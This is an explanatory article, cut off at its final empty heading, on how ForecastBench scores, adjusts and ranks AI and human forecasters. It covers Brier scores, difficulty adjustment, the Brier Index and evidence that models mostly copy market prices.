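# How ForecastBench scores and ranks forecasters

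## The questions and the original Brier score

ForecastBench is a benchmark of how accurately AI systems predict future events, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Every two weeks FRI publishes a set of yes/no questions, collects a probability for each one from large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and scores those probabilities as the outcomes become known. It compares the models with members of the general public and with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. A public leaderboard ranks them all and is updated automatically every night.

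*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original design. Earlier tests of forecasting by language models reused questions that had already resolved. "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose training data stop before the end of that year, but useless for any later model. It is also somewhat uncertain when a model's knowledge stops, because cutoff dates are estimates, later rounds of training can add newer facts, and developers have a financial interest in good scores. ForecastBench avoids these problems by asking questions whose answers nobody knows on the day forecasts are due, so no training set can contain them. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the ForecastBench scores, gives the same reason for ruling out contamination.

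The drawback of this design is that a forecaster's score keeps changing long after the forecasts are submitted, because some questions resolve within a week and others will stay open into the 2030s.

### Market questions and dataset questions

FRI draws its market questions from four sites where a crowd has already given the event a probability: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One question from Metaculus asks whether the Cavendish, the variety that dominates the banana trade, will make up less than half of worldwide banana exports in any year through 2034. When FRI built its question set on 12 July 2024, the Metaculus crowd gave this a 48% probability. That recorded crowd probability is the freeze value. Forecasters give a single forecast for each market question, the probability that the answer will be yes.

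FRI's software generates dataset questions by filling in templates with public data series from five sources: ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), DBnomics (a collection of official statistics), FRED (economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. In July 2024, one question asked whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a given future date than on 21 July, the day forecasts were due. The question included the latest reading, 17.95°C.

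In a dataset question, "a given future date" stands for up to eight resolution dates, from seven days to ten years after the due date, and each needs its own forecast. For the Abbeville question, the answer a week ahead is close to a coin toss, but for 17 January 2025 it is almost certainly no, since January is colder than July. The last three dates are in July again (2027, 2029 and 2034), so the answer is again roughly a coin toss.

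Dataset and market questions probably test somewhat different skills. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), FRI suggested that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where much of the work is looking up data and establishing base rates, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

A forecasting round today has 500 questions, 250 market and 250 dataset. The 2024 design had 1,000, with the same number of each type plus 500 combination questions, each of which paired two ordinary questions from one source. For each pair, the model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. A combination of two dataset questions therefore needed 32 forecasts, four for each of eight dates. In their conference slides,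 Karger and colleagues put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per model per round.

The calendar has changed less. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe a cycle that matches the 2024 one. FRI samples the questions ten days before the due date, which leaves time to survey people. It releases them at midnight UTC on the due date and closes submissions just before the next midnight. FRI gives AI teams a single day and a large number of questions to make it impractical to answer by hand.

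### The Brier score

To score a forecast, FRI takes the difference between the probability and the outcome and squares it. With f for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not):

Brier score = (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. A forecaster's Brier score on a set of questions is the average of these squared differences.

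Why square them? The reason is honesty. Say the forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f. The score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25, the same as reporting 50%, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

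Scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best strategy under such a linear rule is to report 0% or 100%. The forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 70%, but 0.30 from reporting 100%.

The leftover term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event's probability, so a forecaster's skill can't reduce it. It is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance.

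### The July 2024 round

FRI has published one set of human scores, from the round due on 21 July 2024. FRI drew 200 questions from the 1,000 given to the models, leaving out combination questions because expert time is expensive. Five hundred members of the public, recruited through Facebook advertisements and the survey platform Prolific, answered 20 random questions each in an hour-long survey. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days and received a base payment of $1,000. They also started with 20 random questions each, but from about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and take on more questions. FRI scored each group's median forecast on each question. On average, the public median was based on 49 answers per question and the superforecaster median on eight, though some superforecaster medians were based on as few as three.

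Karger and colleagues tested 17 language models with several kinds of prompt. With some prompts, the model gave only a number. Others had the model consider reasons for and against, or included news articles or the freeze value. The table gives Brier scores on the 200 human questions, counting dataset forecasts up to 180 days ahead.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
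|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model with crowd forecasts (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Best model without crowd forecasts (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters clearly outperformed both the public and the best model. In each comparison, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 0.001. That calculation treats every question as independent, and the paper notes that it overstates the certainty if accuracy is correlated across questions on the same topic. The superforecasters led on both kinds of question. Seeing the crowd's forecast helped Claude only on market questions, as one would expect. Adding news articles did not help Claude, whose overall score went from 0.122 to 0.127.

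The models did even worse when the combination questions were added. No human had answered these questions, so the researchers calculated human answers by treating the two events in each pair as independent, which ignores any link between them. Even so, the superforecasters scored 0.076 on the enlarged set, against 0.130 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Many of the market questions had no answer yet when the paper came out, so FRI scored forecasts on them against the crowd's probability from the day before. The 2024 market scores therefore partly measured agreement with the crowd. With the crowd at 48%, for example, a forecast of 40% on the bananas question would score 0.0064, which is excellent, whatever the eventual outcome. The paper justifies this method on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as a question nears its end. That's reasonable for a question about to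 close, but much less so for one with a decade to run.

The overall column is the simple average of the other two, so the mean score for dataset questions and the mean score for market questions count equally. This weighting put the public in second place in the 2024 human comparison, which used 422 dataset forecasts and only 76 market forecasts. If FRI had pooled all 498, the superforecasters would still have led, with about 0.111, but Claude would have passed the public, with roughly 0.133 against 0.143, even without crowd forecasts. A good argument for equal weighting is that pooling would give dataset questions 85% of the score, largely because each of them has several dates.

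Equal weighting also makes half of the superforecasters' score depend on a small number of events. In *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that by 11 August 2026 the score was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset "questions". The 521 must be forecasts, one for each question and date, because the whole human set had only 200 questions. By Dominus's count, 90 of those were market questions, which leaves 110 dataset questions. Five of their eight dates had passed by then, so there could be at most 550 resolved forecasts, which is consistent with the figure of 521.

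Each market question therefore carried about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast. If the superforecasters had given an event an 80% chance, whether it happened would have changed their overall score by about 0.005 for a market question and about 0.0006 for a single dataset forecast. For comparison, second and third place in the 2024 table were 0.001 apart.

### Different forecasters, different questions

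Everyone in that table answered the same 200 questions, so a lower score meant better forecasting. Scores stopped being comparable in this way almost immediately, because the superforecasters answered only one round, while the models that were added later answered whatever questions FRI had drawn that fortnight. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

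Raw Brier scores cannot fairly compare forecasters who answer different questions, because the expected score includes the term p(1 − p), which depends on the question and not on the forecast. A forecaster who correctly says 50% for every coin toss scores 0.25, and nobody could expect to do better on those questions. A second forecaster who says 80% for events that each have a 95% chance of happening can expect a score of about 0.07. Lower scores are better, so the weaker forecaster comes out far ahead because the questions were easier.

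The 2024 paper contains a real example of a model's scores changing only because the questions changed, though it doesn't discuss it. On the same day, with the same prompt and the same crowd forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on the market questions in the human set and 0.078 on those in the full set of 1,000, which includes combination questions. Its score on dataset questions rose from 0.138 in the human set to 0.169 in the full set. The two shifts nearly cancelled, leaving overall scores of 0.122 and 0.123, but each was larger than the 0.025 gap between the superforecasters and the public.

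With each new round, the people and models on the leaderboard had a smaller share of their questions in common. When FRI relaunched ForecastBench in October 2025, it stopped ranking forecasters by raw scores and began subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty from each score.

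## The difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger defined the new score in a 2025 FRI technical report, *ForecastBench: An Updated Ranking Methodology*. The computer scientist Murphy (2026) restates it in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. For each forecast,

adjusted score = Brier score − question difficulty + anchor

A question's difficulty is an estimate of the Brier score that a reference forecaster would get on it. The adjustment subtracts this difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score and adds an anchor, the average difficulty of the whole question pool. Without the anchor, scores would cluster around zero and good forecasters would have negative scores. A forecaster who answered every question in the pool has the same average score before and after the adjustment, because the subtracted difficulties average out to the anchor.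 Always answering 50% therefore still scores 0.25 over the whole pool. A forecaster whose questions were harder than average gets a lower (better) score than the raw one.

A forecaster's score can depend heavily on which questions it answers. Murphy calculated that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance. He also tested a forecasting agent on two sets of ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, of which xAI's Grok 4.20 had answered only one. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the agent's average was 2.8 points higher than Grok's. On the set both had answered, its lead was only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The other 1.4 points arose because the agent scored higher on the set Grok had not answered than on the shared set.

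Comparing forecasters only on shared questions, as Murphy did, is the cleanest solution when possible. But the superforecasters share no questions with recent models, so FRI has to estimate question difficulty instead. It uses a different method for each of the two kinds of question.

### Dataset questions

No crowd gives a probability that Abbeville will be warmer next week. For dataset questions, FRI therefore estimates difficulty from the scores of the forecasters themselves, with a statistical model called two-way fixed effects:

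Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The model has one number for each forecaster and one for each question. The fitting procedure chooses all of them together so that the sum of a forecaster's number and a question's number matches the forecaster's observed score on that question as closely as possible across the whole dataset. The question's number, called the question effect, is its difficulty.

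Suppose that in round 1 a group of humans scores 0.10 and model M scores 0.15. In round 2, M scores 0.20 and a new model, N, scores 0.14. N and the humans never answered the same question, and on raw scores N is well behind. But M's score was 0.05 worse in round 2, and the fixed effects model attributes that to harder questions. Subtracting 0.05 from N's score gives 0.09, which puts N just ahead of the humans.

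This conclusion depends on the gap between two forecasters being the same on every question, apart from random error. N beat M by 0.06 in round 2, so the method assumes that N would also have beaten M by 0.06 in round 1. That can't be exactly right, because knowledge makes a large difference on some questions but doesn't help on a pure coin toss, where even the best forecaster does no better than someone who always says 50%. *An IRT forecasting model* describes an alternative, borrowed from educational testing, that estimates each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how sharply each event separates good forecasters from bad ones.

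The example also assumes that M was equally good in both rounds. A language model's knowledge becomes more out of date every month, which may partly explain why M did worse in round 2. If that explains 0.02 of the change, the questions were only 0.03 harder, N's comparable score is 0.11, and the humans are ahead after all. Without a correction for aging, new questions look harder than they are, and new models' adjusted scores come out too good.

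The Forecasting Research Institute's remedy is to leave old models out of the estimation. The code in its *ForecastBench Stability Analysis* sets an age limit of 365 days from a model's release, while Dominus describes the rule as a year from the training cutoff. The code also drops two dummy forecasters, one that always answers 50% and one that answers at random, because both would be poor for comparing difficulty between rounds. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 however hard the questions are, so including that forecaster would make rounds look more alike in difficulty than they are.

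Because of the age limit, no single model can connect a 2026 entry with the superforecasters of July 2024. The comparison has to pass through a series of models, and an error at any step carries over to every later one. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced the method, Bastani and colleagues warned that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models." In July 2026, FRI wrote that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and announced a new superforecaster round for the fall.

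### Market questions

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, FRI measures difficulty more simply, as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the crowd gave an event 60% that day and it happened, the difficulty is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Every market question comes with its own reference forecast, so FRI doesn't need a chain of models.

The baseline leaderboard uses fixed effects for market questions as well. FRI told Dominus this is because baseline models cannot look up the current price, while tournament entries may use tools, which makes the price a fair standard for them. A fixed effect depends on everyone's forecasts, so a baseline model's score can change when other models' results come in. Dominus compared FRI's published difficulties for 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026 and found that all of them changed on the baseline leaderboard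 and none changed on the tournament leaderboard.

The adjustment can reverse the order of two forecasters. The table shows an example with an anchor of 0.077, roughly its value in August 2026. The last row uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score).

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 15% | 65% |
| Due-date price | 10% | 60% |
| Did the event happen? | No | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.0225 | 0.1225 |
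| Question difficulty | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Adjusted score | 0.0895 | 0.0395 |
| Brier Index | 70 | 80 |

A's Brier score is much better than B's, but A did worse than the crowd on an easy question, while B beat the crowd on a question that the crowd found hard. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price as their forecast would have an adjusted score of exactly 0.077 on both questions.

The adjusted score on a single question can be negative. A forecaster who says 90% when the price is 50% gets −0.163 if the event happens. A negative average has no real square root, so the formula for the index replaces it with zero. According to Murphy, this makes no difference in practice, because all the leading entries have positive averages.

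Researchers outside FRI also adjust scores for difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, takes each person's Brier score and subtracts that of the crowd's median forecast at the time.

### Tests of the adjustment

FRI tested the method in simulations, where researchers know each forecaster's true skill and can check whether a scoring method ranks them correctly. FRI compared it with the raw Brier score, the Peer Score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same question, and the Brier Skill Score, which compares a forecaster with a reference forecast. Dominus reports the results as rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column converts each correlation into the typical (root-mean-square) number of places by which a forecaster's rank is off on a leaderboard of 100.

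| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 |
| Peer Score | 0.81 | 18 |
| Brier Skill Score | 0.78 | 19 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 24 |

The adjustment is a big improvement on raw scores, but a difference of a few places in the ranking means little. The simulated scenarios included question samples on which market-based and forecaster-based estimates of difficulty differed unusually much or unusually little. But a correlation describes the ranking as a whole and doesn't give the error for one unusual entry, such as a group of people who forecast once, in 2024.

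The market adjustment, which subtracts the market's error, is fair to everyone only if a forecaster's results relative to the market don't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus checked 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that the results do depend on difficulty. When the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so the average forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.033 just from getting a harder question.

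Sorting the forecasts by price gave a similar result. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. This makes sense, because a crowd that is almost certain is usually right, which leaves little room for improvement. If an event priced at 2% doesn't happen, the most a forecaster can gain on the market is 0.0004, while a cautious forecast of 20% loses about 0.04. The average result relative to the market varies by 0.035 across this range of prices, twice the margin by which the superforecasters beat the due-date price.

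The effect on the human comparison is tiny. Strong forecasters' results vary less with the price, with a difference of 0.013 among the 90 entries that Dominus could not show to be worse than the market. The superforecasters also had more questions than usual in the middle of the price range and fewer near its ends, and these two effects nearly cancel. Correcting for their mix of questions would increase their margin only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The effect on other entries may be larger, since half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and a forecaster with an unusual share of these is at a disadvantage.

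### What the Brier Index means

In March 2026, FRI made the Brier Index the main number on its leaderboards because it is easier to interpret than the Brier score. The superforecasters' Brier score at the time, 0.086, is in squared units of probability, which few people find intuitive. Its square root, about 0.29, is in ordinary units of probability. The index subtracts this root from 1, so that higher scores are better, and multiplies the result by 100. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100, one who always answers 50% gets 50, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer gets 0.

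The superforecasters' index was 70.6. Kučinskas and colleagues explain this as the score of an imaginary forecaster who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It does not mean the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51.

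This interpretation is exact for raw Brier scores but only approximate on the leaderboard, which applies the square root to adjusted scores. For example, Forecaster B in the table above has an index of 80 after giving 65% to an event that happened. A high index also does not mean that the probabilities can be trusted as they stand. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which also reports its results as a Brier Index, notes that a forecaster can score well by telling likely events from unlikely ones while being overconfident about both.

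The square root also makes the same reduction in Brier score add more points to the index when the score is already low. Cutting a Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 points, while cutting it from 0.04 to 0.03 adds 2.7.

None of this changes the order of forecasters, provided that FRI averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. For the overall score, which combines dataset and market questions, FRI could instead calculate an index for each type of question and average the two, which can change the order. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.16 on dataset questions and 0.04 on market questions, and another has 0.0961 on both. The second has the better average Brier score, so averaging the Brier scores first puts the second ahead, with an index of 69.0 against 68.4. Averaging the two indices would put the first ahead, by 70 to 69.

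FRI calculates the overall index from the average of the dataset and market Brier scores rather than by averaging the two indices. In a leaderboard snapshot from 20 April 2026 that Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions, 80.3 on market questions and 70.9 overall. Converting the first two indices to Brier scores, averaging those and converting the average back to an index gives 70.9, while averaging the indices gives 72.1. The overall index of the top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, matches the same calculation. The overall index therefore ranks forecasters in the same order as their averaged Brier scores.

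Murphy's own results use the other method. The agent's overall score of 73.3 is the average of 83.8 on market questions and 62.7 on dataset questions, and would be about 71.2 if calculated FRI's way. The 73.3 also isn't adjusted for question difficulty, so comparing it with the superforecasters' 70.9 doesn't show which of them forecasts better.

### Does the index reward honesty?

The Brier Index is not strictly proper, so honest forecasts are not guaranteed to give the best expected result. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) introduced the index, Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that it was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that a strictly proper score keeps this property under a straight-line rescaling but may lose it under a curved one, such as the square root used in the index. FRI agreed and withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026.

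On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points. Like any score based on unsquared distance, it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70.

With ten independent questions of this kind, exaggerating to 100% no longer raises the expected index. Answering 100% to all of them gives an expected index of about 47.4, compared with about 54.6 for answering 70%. In FRI's calculations, published with its correction, the best answer for ten such questions is already very close to the honest 70%.

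Exaggerating a forecast raises the expected Brier score but also makes the score more variable. Because the index is curved, a very good result gains more points than an equally bad one loses, so variability raises the expected index. This effect is large on one question. Over many questions, good and bad luck average out and the Brier score settles near its expected value, so variability adds little. The forecaster then does best by minimizing the expected Brier score, which means forecasting honestly.

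This argument depends on the questions being reasonably independent. A hundred questions that all depend on the same election would behave more like one question. Kučinskas and colleagues concede that many forecasting questions are related, but reply that ForecastBench covers many subjects and time horizons and scores each model on hundreds of questions. Their reply seems right, and the incentive to exaggerate on ForecastBench is probably negligible. The error in the original claim never affected the rankings, because the square root comes after the averaging.

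### Why the index changes over time

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August. They made no new forecasts in that time, and only one more of their market questions resolved. Dominus says that question made only a marginal difference.

On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the due-date market price, a difference of −0.0173 in their favor. The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to this difference. The change in their adjusted score came from that average, which rose by 36.9% as harder questions entered the pool.

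The change also affects comparisons between forecasters. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared the superforecasters with the best AI entry. It converted their market indices back into Brier scores and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. The table repeats that calculation with the August anchor, assuming both did exactly as well relative to the market as in April.

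| Market questions | With April anchor | With August anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| AI entry's adjusted score | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| AI entry's Brier Index | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| AI entry's extra error | 51% | 33% |

With the same forecasts, the AI's extra error falls from about half to a third, and the gap between the indices shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.8. Good Judgment calculated the percentage correctly from that day's leaderboard, but it depends on which other questions are in the pool. The same goes for FRI's statement in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse than the superforecasters'.

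The two adjusted scores differ by 0.020 in both columns because the anchor is part of each score and cancels out. For the same reason, changing the anchor alone cannot change the forecasters' ranking.

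## The leaderboards, the rules for outside teams and the use of market prices

A model's score on market questions depends heavily on whether it is given the market price (the crowd's probability) before answering. FRI has a baseline leaderboard for models given no market prices or other help, and a tournament leaderboard for systems that may use both. A preliminary leaderboard shows early results for new entries.

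| | Baseline | Tournament | Preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | Models run by FRI | Models run by FRI, outside teams, human groups | New entries, with the superforecasters for comparison |
| Help allowed | None beyond a standard prompt | Any method based on language models | Same as tournament |
| Market prices | Not given | Freeze value given; teams may look up newer prices | Not relevant |
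| Questions that count | Dataset and market | Dataset and market | Dataset only |
| When a new entry appears | After 50 days | After 50 days | Once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about 10 days |

The baseline leaderboard is meant to track progress in the models themselves. FRI gives every model the same basic prompts, with no search engine and no extra training for the task. The tournament leaderboard shows how accurate AI forecasting can be with every available aid. FRI enters its own models there too, with the freeze value in the prompt, so one model can appear on both leaderboards.

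FRI told Dominus, the pseudonymous forum author who analyzed the benchmark's data in August 2026, that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. FRI was still publishing difficulty estimates for it that month. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues pointed out that more capable models might search for prediction markets without being told to, which would make the two leaderboards less distinct. But without the baseline leaderboard, FRI would have no ranking of how well models answer market questions when they can't see the price.

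### How an outside team takes part

A team starts by emailing FRI the addresses of the people who will upload its forecasts. FRI then sets up a private cloud folder and confirms the next due date. In their guide for entrants, Bastani and colleagues recommend a trial run on an earlier question set, because the real round leaves little time to fix a broken program.

The round runs from 00:00 to 23:59:59 UTC on the due date. In that time, the team downloads the 500 questions, gives its models whatever information it chooses, and uploads the forecasts. FRI publishes the forecasts one day later, so anyone can check the scores or analyze the data.

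According to the autumn 2025 guide, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) starts resolving forecasts after 14 days. In July 2026, FRI wrote that entries typically reach the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, so it now seems to start sooner. The threshold of 225 resolved dataset questions is 90% of the 250 in a round.

An early rank depends on a narrow set of forecasts. Dataset questions first resolve a week after the due date, and next at 30 days. An entry that appears on the preliminary leaderboard after ten days has therefore been tested only on forecasts one week ahead. At 50 days, its dataset score covers forecasts one week and one month ahead, and its market score covers whichever questions have closed.

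Teams cannot avoid difficult questions by leaving them blank. An entry must cover at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and FRI fills any gaps with 50%. Gaps can hurt a team's score on market questions, where the due-date price has an average Brier score of about 0.077 and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A team that left 5% of its market questions blank would have an average score about 0.009 worse than if it had submitted the due-date price for them. That is half the margin by which the superforecasters beat the due-date price.

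A team can have more than one entry. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a team called Torchcast had three on the preliminary leaderboard. Each additional entry gives a team another chance to do well by luck, which matters especially if the team publicizes only its best one.

Teams do not have to publish their code, though FRI will link to it on the project's wiki if they do. Karger and colleagues released the benchmark's own code under the permissive MIT license. Teams can also stay anonymous, and the tournament leaderboard hides those that do unless the reader switches on "show anonymous teams". The default view can therefore undercount the AI systems ahead of the superforecasters. In July 2026, one of the hidden entries ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

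### Why new entries wait 50 days

A forecaster's first few results are largely luck. To decide how long to wait, FRI ran a stability analysis of how closely early rankings match later ones. Dominus reports that for market questions the correlation levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and that after 50 days about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there, compared with the 25% expected if the early ranking were pure chance.

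Fifty days is a reasonable compromise, since a longer wait would add little once the correlation levels off. But the ranking at that point is still rough. With a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, an entry on a leaderboard of 100 typically shifts by 13 to 18 places, and about three in ten entries that start in the top quarter fall out of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis also supports the early results on the preliminary leaderboard. It expects many of the systems ahead of the superforecasters there to stay ahead on dataset questions. That may well be right, but this expectation doesn't cover market questions, which make up half of the overall score.

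### What a model gains from seeing the price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on the tournament leaderboard's market questions. It was eight months old, and one would expect some of the newer models on the benchmark to be better. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was largely copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

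Copying also hides progress, because an old model can copy a price as well as a new one can. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year on the tournament leaderboard and by 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard, where models had no prices to copy.

FRI measures market questions against the due-date price so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. This does not lower the rank of models that copy the price, because the same amount is subtracted from every forecaster's score on a given question. A model that copies a good price still finishes ahead of every model that does worse than the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirms this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. Within each round, ranking the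 models by their margin over the price gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

FRI has its baseline models answer the same questions twice, once with the market price (the freeze value) in the prompt and once without it. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of these forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price improved the market index in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points.

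Dominus also calculated the score of an imaginary forecaster who submits the freeze value unchanged on every question. On 3,175 resolved questions, the freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price, which is recorded ten days later. Adding the 0.0076 difference to the August anchor of 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0845, or a Brier Index of 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line and recommends that FRI show it on the leaderboard. The table compares it with other scores on market questions in August 2026.

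| Forecaster | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| FRI's models without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| FRI's models with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Submitting the freeze value | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Submitting the due-date price | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, FRI's models were barely better than someone who always answers 50%. With it, they were still worse than the price, so on average their changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast by searching for evidence, similarly found that every model it tested with price access, up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, moved close to the crowd's forecasts without reliably beating them. The paper hides the price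 for its main results, arguing that "a market-visible comparison measures price-copying, not forecasting."

### The test of 527 entries

A few models might beat the price even if most do worse. To check, Dominus took the 527 entries, excluding reference and dummy forecasters, that had at least 50 resolved market questions on 11 August 2026. The measure is again the entry's squared error minus the due-date price's, so a negative average means the entry beat the price.

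An entry might have a negative average only because it happened to get favorable questions. Dominus therefore used a bootstrap. This draws a random sample from the entry's own questions, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the average. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the average depends on which questions the entry got. If the middle 95% of the results are all on one side of zero, the difference from the price is statistically significant.

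By this standard, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price. Only the superforecaster median and the system that Cassi AI submitted on 10 May 2026 were significantly better.

| | Average difference from the due-date price | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

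But with so many tests, a few entries will look better than the price by luck. Two entries passed the test, which is about how many would pass by chance if the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the price were exactly as good as the price.

Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of all the results it accepts. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. (The 442 is larger than the original 437 because the correction becomes less strict when a large share of the tests give clear results.)

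If only one of the 527 entries beat the price, it would need a p-value below 0.0001 to be significant after the correction, but the smallest that 2,000 resamples can give is 0.0005. The result therefore doesn't show that nobody can beat the price.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out in July, before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less so for Cassi. FRI singled out Cassi's system for its high score on market questions, and the August test used largely the same results. A system chosen for a high score will tend to look good when tested again on the same data, so Cassi's p-value of 0.004 probably overstates the evidence.

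Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they "were shown", but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is more accurate than the freeze value that FRI supplies. An entry that copied every freeze value would on average be 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions the test would count it as significantly worse. It is fairer to compare the published leaderboard with the copier line of 70.93, which 204 of the 273 entries (75%) failed to beat. This count doesn't account for luck, but it suggests that most entries would have done at least as well by submitting the freeze value.

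Murphy found a similar result with a different set of questions. He compared his own agent, Cassi's system, Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B, all of which used the crowd's forecast on market questions. None significantly beat a baseline that just submits the market price. His agent came closest, with an index of 83.8 against the baseline's 81.5, but there were only 200 market questions. On dataset questions, which have no market price, the baseline used historical base rates, and his agent beat it by a significant 4.5 points.

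A forecaster who does worse than the market price can still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research tested for this by predicting outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together. If adding the forecast improves the predictions, the forecast contains new information. For FRI's own runs of leading models between July 2024 and May 2026, the improvement was about 0.001 nats (a logarithmic unit), which is like raising the probability given to what actually happened from 60% to 60.06%. For superforecasters, it was about 0.09 nats, which is like raising that probability from 60% to about 66%.

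The human figure comes from a single round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The model figure excludes outside teams' systems, which can search for evidence. Vaticinus found that these systems did slightly better, but describes the result as fragile.

### Why resemblance does not prove copying

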